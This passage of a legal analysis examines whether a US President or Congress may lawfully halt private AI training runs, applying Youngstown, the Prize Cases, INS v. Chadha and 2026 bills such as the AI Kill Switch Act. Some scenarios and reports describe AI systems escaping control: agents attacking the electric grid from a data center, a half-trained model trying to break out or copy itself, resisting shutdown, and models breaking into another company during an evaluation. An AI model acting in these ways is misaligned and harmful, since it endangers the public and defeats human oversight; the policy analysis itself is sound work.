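The government would read this record as congressional silence, which would put Order A in the second category. A Harvard Law Review essay notes that Congress has not enacted a comprehensive framework for regulating AI. None of the laws above specifies how a President should respond to a dangerous training run, and Congress has never voted on whether he may stop one.

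A developer would argue that Congress has chosen to fund AI research, ask for voluntary standards, study the risks and control exports rather than halt training. On this argument, a President who shuts down domestic training replaces that policy with his own, which would put Order A in the third category.

The spending is the weakest part of the developer's argument. Congress funds much medical research and still lets the FDA keep unsafe drugs off the market, so funding an activity doesn't imply that nobody may ever stop it. Chief Justice Vinson made a similar argument in 1952, citing the $130 billion that Congress had appropriated for defense and military aid since the Korean War began, but he didn't persuade the majority.

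The pattern of foreign targets is stronger evidence because it shows where Congress stopped when it wrote prohibitions. But most of those laws dealt with trade, investment or spying, so Congress may not have been thinking about dangerous training runs at all. For that reason, it seems somewhat better to read Congress as silent on the question. Order A would probably fall between the second and third categories on Rehnquist's spectrum.

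The second category would help the President less than it helped President Reagan in *Dames & Moore*, where the Court relied on the "general tenor" of related statutes and on Congress's acceptance of earlier settlements. The general tenor of the AI statutes is to speed up development, and Congress has had no practice to accept because no President has ever ordered a private company to stop a training run.

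### Why an unpassed bill shows less than the 1947 vote

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that lawmakers are more willing to regulate AI development but warns that doing so might take a while. A developer might argue that Congress has considered restricting AI and declined, much as it declined to let Presidents seize factories during strikes.

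The comparison with Youngstown is weak. In 1947 the House voted down the power Truman later used, and Congress then passed a detailed law for the same kind of emergency that did not include that power. The law is stronger evidence than the vote because it shows what Congress chose as well as what it rejected.

A bill that never reaches a vote shows neither approval nor refusal by Congress. It may have died because the session ended or because members disagreed about an unrelated clause. Some members may have thought the President already had the power, as happened with the seizure bill of 1941. A pending bill isn't a refusal either.

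Pending bills matter more under the major questions doctrine, where they help show that a question is politically important, than in Jackson's framework, where the issue is what Congress wants. A pending bill shows only what its sponsors want. But if Congress passed a law on dangerous models after voting down an amendment that would have let the President halt training, Order A would be in almost the same position as Truman's seizure.

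### The powers the President has himself

Very few presidential powers are beyond Congress's control. Just Security's examples are vetoing bills, granting pardons, removing high-ranking officials the president has appointed and recognizing foreign governments. Stopping private research is unlike these, so Order A would almost certainly fail in the third category. In the second category, the government could try to rely on four narrower powers.

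| Power | What the President could order | Whether it would stop a private training run in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Command of the armed forces | Military units to stop their own training runs | No |
| Repelling sudden attacks | The shutdown of a data center that is the source of an attack | Yes, at that data center and while the danger lasts |
| Protecting federal property and personnel | Federal networks to disconnect, and agents to guard people and buildings | Only if the run is part of an attack on them |
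| Control of federal contracts and computers | National laboratories to stop training, and agencies to cancel contracts | Only if it uses federal computers |

Jackson's treatment of military command leaves little room for Order A. He would have interpreted this power very broadly when a President turned it "against the outside world", but not when a President turned it inward over a lawful labor dispute. Training a model is also a lawful business. Under the Third Amendment, even in wartime, the army can lodge soldiers in private houses only as the law prescribes. Jackson's reasoning suggests that if a President needs Congress's permission to do that, command of the army can't give him control of industry.

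The power to protect federal property and personnel comes largely from *In re Neagle* (1890). The Attorney General had assigned a deputy marshal to guard Justice Stephen Field, whose life had been threatened. When the man who had made the threat attacked Field, the marshal shot him dead, and California charged the marshal with murder. The Supreme Court ordered the marshal's release, holding that the executive branch could protect a federal judge without a specific statute. By the same reasoning, a President could act against a model that was breaking into military networks. But the marshal was responding to an actual attack, and the case doesn't suggest that a President could halt training because a model might someday pose a threat.

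Federal contracts give the President leverage only over developers that want government business, and courts limit what he can demand even from them. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order against buying from companies that permanently replaced strikers, because federal labor law allowed companies to replace them. No statute gives companies a comparable right to train AI models, so a contract clause against large training runs might fare better in court, at least if it applied to work for the government.

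### The Prize Cases

The best precedent for stopping a private data center is the *Prize Cases* (1863). After Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, President Lincoln ordered a blockade of Southern ports. Congress was not in session and had not declared war. The Navy captured several merchant ships, some owned by people in Richmond, Virginia. The owners argued the captures were unlawful because only Congress can put the country at war.

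The Supreme Court ruled for the government, 5–4. Justice Robert Grier reasoned that a President doesn't start a war by resisting one that somebody else has begun, and that the President must meet force with force without waiting for Congress. Grier also left it to the President to judge whether the rebellion was serious enough to treat as a war.

The Prize Cases help a President who wants to stop a data center, because Lincoln took private property, some of it American-owned, without a statute that mentioned blockades. But the decision is limited because Lincoln was responding to an attack that had already happened. Grier also relied on laws of 1795 and 1807 that let Presidents use force against invasion and insurrection, and Congress had approved Lincoln's measures in August 1861, well before the Court ruled. The four dissenters thought the captures were lawful only from July 1861, when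 Congress recognized the conflict.

### An attack from a known data center

Suppose AI agents running in a data center in Nevada are shutting down parts of the electric grid in several states. Engineers have traced the attack to the building, and the company that runs it can't stop the agents. The President orders the company to cut the building's power and sends federal agents to do it if the company refuses. The shutdown also stops a training run in the same building.

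The President would have a strong case because the harm is under way, its source is known, and the order covers one building. Much of the reasoning against Truman also wouldn't apply. Justice Burton expressly set aside cases of "imminent invasion or threatened attack", and Justice Clark thought a President had extensive authority in a grave emergency if Congress had provided no procedure for it.

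The case is strongest if a foreign government is directing the agents, since that resembles an ordinary armed attack. If nobody is directing them, the *Prize Cases* are a less certain guide, because they involved an organized enemy with an army and territory. No court has decided whether software acting by itself can start a war in the legal sense. The government could still rely on the protective power if the blackout disabled federal facilities.

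It might not need either power. Attacking the grid through computers is a federal crime, and a judge can issue a warrant within hours. In 2021 the FBI used one to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned servers. If a warrant would be quick enough, a court following Clark might expect the President to get one. His own power matters most before a judge can act or when a warrant wouldn't let agents do what is needed.

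A judge might also worry about how the next President would use a ruling that upheld the halt. A lecture published by LawAI predicts that AI crises, including attacks by autonomous weapons, will expand presidential emergency powers. The best safeguard is to base the ruling on the facts of the attack. To stop training at every other developer as well, the President would need separate evidence that their training runs were part of the attack.

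### How long the power would last

The Constitution sets no deadline, but a power to repel an attack should end soon after the attack does. Once engineers had removed the agents and checked the building, the President would need some other authority to keep it closed.

Lincoln acted without Congress for about eleven weeks, from the first blockade order on April 19 until the special session he had called opened on July 4. A court would probably allow a president much less time now, because Congress can meet within days. In 1933 it took three days to approve President Roosevelt's closing of the banks, and it authorized force within a week of the September 11 attacks.

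The War Powers Resolution of 1973 offers a rough comparison. It wouldn't apply to an order telling a company to switch off its computers, but it shows how long Congress thought a President should be able to fight without its approval. A President who sends armed forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days if the forces need the time to leave safely. Order A's 180 days are twice that 90-day maximum.

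### A warning about a training run

Now suppose no attack has taken place. A developer is 30 days into a 116-day training run, and a group of respected scientists tells the President that the finished model could probably help someone design a pandemic virus. He orders the developer to stop.

The scientists may well be right, but before anybody is hurt, the developer has to finish the model, the model has to be as capable as the scientists fear, and someone has to get hold of it and use it. The run also has 86 days left, which is enough time for the President to ask Congress for a law. The President's power to repel attacks exists largely because Congress can't always act in time, so it hardly applies when Congress can.

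A presidential power based on expert warnings would also be hard to limit. Scientists sometimes give similar warnings about research on viruses, and a President could use the same argument to close a university laboratory. Jackson objected to the power Truman claimed for the same reason, that nobody could know its limits.

The government's best reply is that some harms can't be undone. If a model copied itself to computers around the world during training, a law passed the following week would come too late. This is a good argument when there is evidence that such a harm is about to happen. Logs showing that the half-trained model was already trying to break out of the developer's network would make the case much more like the Nevada one, because a President doesn't have to wait for the harm to begin before acting. The argument is weaker if the evidence is a forecast of what the model could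 do in three months.

A judge who believed the scientists might still look for a way to allow a short pause, like the brief seizure subject to congressional approval that Frankfurter left open. An order stopping only this run for two weeks, sent to Congress the same day with a request for a law, would therefore have a better chance than Order A, though probably still not a good one. If Congress voted the request down, the order would fall into the third category and the developer could expect to win.

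## Writing a statute that would survive review

Congress could avoid most of these disputes by passing a statute that lets an official stop training runs. Congress's power over interstate commerce almost certainly covers an industry that sells to customers in every state. A halt under a clear statute would fall in Jackson's first category. But a loosely written statute could still fail in court, or could give the official more power than Congress intended.

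Two bills from 2026 are good tests of the drafting. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9917, and it went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, would pause advanced AI development directly. It faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Neither bill had become law by early December.

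### Tariff laws as drafting models

In *Learning Resources*, the majority contrasted IEEPA with laws in which Congress explicitly gave Presidents a limited tariff power. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 is the best model for a statute authorizing a halt. It lets the President impose an import surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days if the country has a large and serious balance-of-payments deficit or the dollar is about to lose significant value. Only an Act of Congress can extend the surcharge. Even a power this limited can be useful, since President Trump invoked section 122 on the day he lost the tariff case.

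| Tariff law | What must happen first | Limits | What a halt statute could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 122 (1974) | A serious payments problem | 15% and 150 days | A short deadline that only Congress can extend |
| Section 201 (1974) | A separate commission finds that imports are seriously injuring an American industry | 50 percentage points, and four years at first | A finding by technical experts before the order |
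| Section 338 (1930) | A foreign country discriminates against American trade | 50% | A trigger that depends on particular conduct |

A statute on halting AI training cannot exactly copy the caps on tariff rates, because a training run either continues or stops. Congress would have to limit the power in other ways, such as by the size of the runs it covers and the length of the halt.

### Naming the power to stop training

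The first clause should use the word "training" to satisfy the major questions doctrine. Gorsuch thought that "tax on imported goods" would have been clear enough for tariffs, and a power to "order a developer to stop, or not to begin, a training run" is at least as clear. A general verb such as "regulate" would lead to another dispute over whether it includes the power to prohibit training.

If Congress wants to allow an industry-wide halt, the statute should also say so explicitly. Otherwise, a developer could accept that an official may stop one dangerous run but argue that stopping every large run at once is a different and much bigger power.

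California's legislature came close to suitable wording in 2024 with S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which it defined to include ending the training of a covered model. The clause only required developers to be able to stop, so a federal drafter would still have to give an official the power to order a shutdown.

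### Which runs the statute covers

With a precise threshold, developers know whether the law applies to them and judges have something definite to enforce, but the threshold goes out of date.

If the price of computing halves every two years, a run of 10^26 operations, which costs about $139 million today on the figures used earlier, would cost about $35 million in four years. A threshold fixed in operations would therefore gradually reach smaller companies. The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite problem because its threshold is in dollars. It covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at market prices. That amount buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations today and would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 in four years, so the Act would cover a run of 10^26 operations now but not then.

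Neither kind of threshold accounts for better training methods. If developers learn to achieve the same abilities with a tenth of the computing power, a dangerous run could fall below both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) concedes that new development methods could make even a proposed worldwide halt less effective.

Congress could instead drop the numerical threshold and cover any training run the Secretary considers dangerous. That wording would never go out of date, but a developer would argue that it lets one official decide which AI research is legal.

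As a compromise, Congress could write a threshold into the statute and expressly authorize an agency to change it by rule. How well this works depends on how much freedom the agency gets. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill about testing advanced AI, starts at 10^26 operations and allows a new definition only if Congress approves it, according to a summary by Congress Docket. Requiring that approval is very safe constitutionally, but Congress might take years to give it.

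The AI Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary much more freedom. The Secretary must redefine the covered companies and technology within 90 days and then every year, considering several listed factors and any others "as the Secretary determines relevant". A court would probably accept that Congress had delegated the definitions. But nothing in the bill prevents the Secretary from lowering the $100 million threshold to $1 million, so a developer would argue that the bill sets no real limit.

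A statutory range for the threshold seems better than either a fixed number or full agency discretion. Congress could start the threshold at 10^26 operations and let the agency move it anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27, as long as the law stays focused on the largest training runs. The agency could then adjust the threshold quickly, and a judge could easily tell if it had exceeded its authority.

### The trigger and the findings

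The statute's main answer to a nondelegation challenge is its trigger, the condition for using the power. "Dangerous" is too vague to serve well as a trigger. A list of harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, gives a court the boundary that was missing in *Panama Refining*.

The statute should also require the official to cite evidence about the particular run, which would codify the natural limit that Order C needs.

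Drafters must also choose whether the government can halt training on the basis of a forecast or only after an event. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a "covered incident" that "has occurred", such as an AI system causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down. A court can easily check whether an incident has occurred, but a half-trained model may not have done anything yet, so a law with this requirement would often be useless for stopping training. A forecast can be made in time, but judges have trouble testing it. A reasonable compromise is to require results from tests on a saved copy of the half-trained model, which both sides' experts can examine.

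### Who may order a halt

It is safer for Congress to give the power to halt training to an agency head than to the President, because the APA would apply to the agency head's order. If Congress prefers the President, it should expressly subject his order to judicial review and require written findings.

Few foreign laws offer a model. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. Six of those let a public authority order a halt. (The seventh, California's AI Transparency Act, makes a provider revoke the license of a customer who removes its labeling features.)

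| Law | Who may order a halt | What the order stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission for general-purpose models, and national authorities for other systems | Availability on the market |
| South Korea, informatization act | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | A system in operation |
| South Korea, AI act | The science minister, after finding a breach of safety duties | The breach, which may mean ending the service |
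| Vietnam, AI law | State agencies, after a serious incident | A system in operation or on the market |
| China, generative AI rules | Regulators, if the provider won't correct a problem or the case is serious | The service |
| China, rules on human-like AI | Regulators, if the provider won't correct a problem | The service |

None of these powers targets a training run. The Commission's power comes closest because it covers the underlying model, but it is a power to restrict the model on the market or withdraw it. Some companies have made promises about development. OpenAI's policy, for instance, commits it to "halt further development" at its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the policy itself gives no official the power to enforce that commitment.

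Perez also found that none of the forty instruments fully explains what a developer must preserve during a halt or when it may resume. A training statute should cover both. It could let the developer save the partly trained model and require the official to lift the order as soon as the danger he identified is gone. Without a duty to lift the order early, a developer that fixed the problem on day three might have to wait until day thirty.

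### Why Congress can't keep a veto

Congress cannot let either house cancel a halt with a simple resolution, because the Supreme Court ruled out that kind of check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation under a power Congress had given the Attorney General. The same statute let either house overrule a suspension, and the House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five other people in December 1975.

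The Court ruled for Chadha 7–2. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the House's resolution changed Chadha's legal rights and was therefore an exercise of lawmaking power. Under the Constitution, a bill can become law only after both houses pass it and present it to the President. A resolution passed by both houses is still invalid if the President can't sign or veto it, and the Court soon affirmed a decision against a two-house legislative veto.

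Justice White, dissenting, warned that the ruling forced Congress to choose between refusing to delegate power and losing control of it. His concern applies well to AI, where Congress may want officials to act quickly but may not trust them with the power for long.

In *Chadha*, the Court also struck down only the one-house veto and left the Attorney General's power in place. If a halt statute included such a veto, a court might do the same, leaving the official with the power but without the check. Congress's check on emergency powers weakened in a similar way. The National Emergencies Act originally let the two houses end an emergency without the President, but after *Chadha*, Congress replaced that with a joint resolution, which he can veto.

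An expiry date works much better than relying on Congress to end a halt by resolution. If every member votes, overriding a President's veto of that resolution takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. If the halt expires unless Congress passes a law extending it, 218 representatives or 51 senators can end it by voting no, and 41 senators can usually do so with a filibuster.

The disadvantage is that a halt could lapse just because Congress was slow. The statute could guarantee a vote in each house within 20 days and rule out a filibuster, although either house could later change those rules. Congress could also require the official to report a planned halt and wait before imposing it. *Chadha* allows that, but a waiting period would suit an industry-wide pause better than an emergency.

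Congress can put an expiry date on the power itself as well as on each order. The testing program proposed in a 2025 Senate bill would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, as LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains. Congress would then have to revisit the law, and the technology will probably have changed a great deal by that time.

### Reports and a route to court

A report gives members of Congress the facts they need to decide whether to extend a halt. Requiring reports on industry-wide halts also helps the government in court, because Justice Barrett could treat the requirement as a contextual clue that Congress authorized such halts. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report on every shutdown order but sets no deadline. A halt statute should set one, such as 48 hours.

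The review clause should name a court, a deadline and a standard. With such a clause, a developer wouldn't have to worry about *Dalton* or bring an ultra vires claim. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, the Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The request doesn't suspend the order. The company may also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

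On that timetable, a 30-day halt could end before the court had read the briefs. Congress should therefore also set a deadline for the decision, perhaps 20 days.

Congress must also decide whether a developer that ignores the order may challenge it when the government sues. The price law upheld in *Yakus* required sellers to challenge a price rule promptly through a special procedure and barred them from arguing at a criminal trial that the rule was invalid. A similar clause would discourage developers from training first and litigating later. But *Yakus* relied partly on the needs of war, so the clause would also give developers another constitutional argument and may not be worth including.

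### The AI Kill Switch Act as a power over training

After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order a company to "take action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The Secretary acts through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists possible actions, such as stopping a model from producing output, ending users' access and shutting the system down.

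Training isn't on the list. The government could argue that the list only gives examples and that stopping the next training run is sometimes a proportionate response. A court would probably reject this if it treated the question as major, because every listed action concerns a system already in use. The definition of a covered company also supports limiting the statute to systems in use. A half-trained model has no customers or revenue, but the definition requires that the company make the technology available to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

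Read literally, the revenue test would exempt even a finished model in the year of its release, because the model earned nothing the year before. The government would reply that the test applies to all of a company's covered technology together, but the drafters could easily write that into the text.

The exception for testing is also awkward, because an incident doesn't count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, during an internal evaluation. Under the bill, OpenAI could have argued that the exception covered the attack, and the government would have answered that it stopped being a test once the agents reached the open internet. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) presented the bill as coming days after the attack, but the draft is dated July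 13, before OpenAI disclosed its role.

The sponsors describe the bill more broadly than its text allows. A press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text requires an incident before that power can be used, and a judge would follow the text.

Its penalties are large enough to make most companies obey. A company that defies an order could owe up to $20 million a day, while leaving the 25,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples idle wastes about $1.2 million of computing a day.

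### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligent AI. The bill would also suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator is "up and running" and has set clear rules. The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The cluster in the earlier examples would reach that threshold in less than 12 days.

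This bill is far less vulnerable to a major questions challenge than the AI Kill Switch Act, because Congress itself would make the major decision. The start of the pause also raises no nondelegation problem, because no official chooses whether to impose it.

The provision ending the pause is more open to challenge. Stan reports that the pause would last until the new department is fully staffed and has made its rules. A President who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving positions unfilled, so a developer might argue that Congress had let the President decide how long a nationwide ban should last. The government would answer, correctly, that Congress may make a law depend on a later event, but "fully staffed" defines that event poorly. A fixed end date would remove the problem.

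The definition of superintelligence also needs work. The sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, while Stan describes the introduced bill as covering systems that beat humans at most of them. A developer could more easily argue that models already on the market meet the "match" standard than that they beat humans at most tasks.

The bill would also ban AI with certain "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has such traits. The objection matters mainly because violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and courts require criminal laws to give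 fair warning of what they forbid. It doesn't show that Congress lacks the power to ban such AI.

| Clause | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Names the power to stop training | No, only to stop or restrict systems in use | Yes, and Congress imposes the pause itself |
| Threshold | Computing worth more than $100 million, plus a revenue test | 10^25 operations |
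| Trigger | A defined incident that has already occurred | None, because the pause starts at once |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Congress starts the pause, and the new department's progress ends it |
| Time limit | None | No fixed date |
| Route to court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | None in the sponsors' summary |

### Sample wording, attacked and repaired

A short halt statute might begin like this:

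> The Secretary of Commerce may order a developer to stop a training run of more than 10^26 operations for up to 30 days if the run threatens national security.

This language grants the power explicitly and would support Order C much better than any existing law does. A developer's lawyer would attack "threatens national security" first. The phrase doesn't identify a kind of threat or require any evidence, so an official could use it against a company that had annoyed the President. The lawyer would then point out that the 30-day limit does little to restrain the Secretary, who could issue a new order on day 31 or send the same order to every developer.

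Developers could also get around the wording. A company could split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations into two runs of 6 × 10^25, each below the threshold, and start the second from the model that the first produced.

A repaired version might look like this:

> 1. The Secretary of Commerce may order a developer to stop or not begin a covered training run. The Secretary must first find, from evidence about that run, a substantial risk that the model will materially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or will escape the developer's control.
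> 2. A run is covered if all the training behind the model totals more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary may by rule set another threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 to cover only the largest runs.
> 3. An order ends after 30 days, or sooner if the risk has gone. The Secretary may not stop the same run again unless an Act of Congress allows it.
> 4. The Secretary may stop all covered training runs at once, for no more than 60 days, after finding that they share the risk in paragraph 1. Only an Act of Congress may extend that halt.
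> 5. The Secretary must send Congress each order and its evidence within 48 hours. A developer may challenge an order in a federal court of appeals, which must decide within 20 days and set aside findings that lack substantial evidence.

The developer would now have to argue mostly about facts. It could argue that "substantial risk" is only a prediction, but courts usually defer to officials on predictions, and the statute identifies the harms that count. Paragraph 4 is the most vulnerable to challenge because it allows a halt across the industry. A majority applying the current nondelegation test would probably uphold it, given the specific finding and the 60-day limit.

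Justice Thomas might still object that the statute delegates core legislative power, however clear its wording. Congress could partly answer him by writing the ban itself: "No developer may continue a covered training run after the Secretary finds" the risk in paragraph 1. The Secretary would then find a fact instead of making a rule. Justice Gorsuch has accepted laws that work this way, but either justice could reply that judging a "substantial risk" involves too much discretion to count as finding a fact.

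Congress could avoid the objection by ordering the halt itself and giving no official a role in it. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced in March 2026, would do this for data center construction. Its operative text, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, begins "A moratorium is hereby imposed" and keeps the moratorium in force until later legislation "expressly terminates" it. A training halt written this way would leave developers no delegation to challenge. But if the danger turned out to be a false alarm, developers would have to wait for Congress to lift the halt by passing another law.
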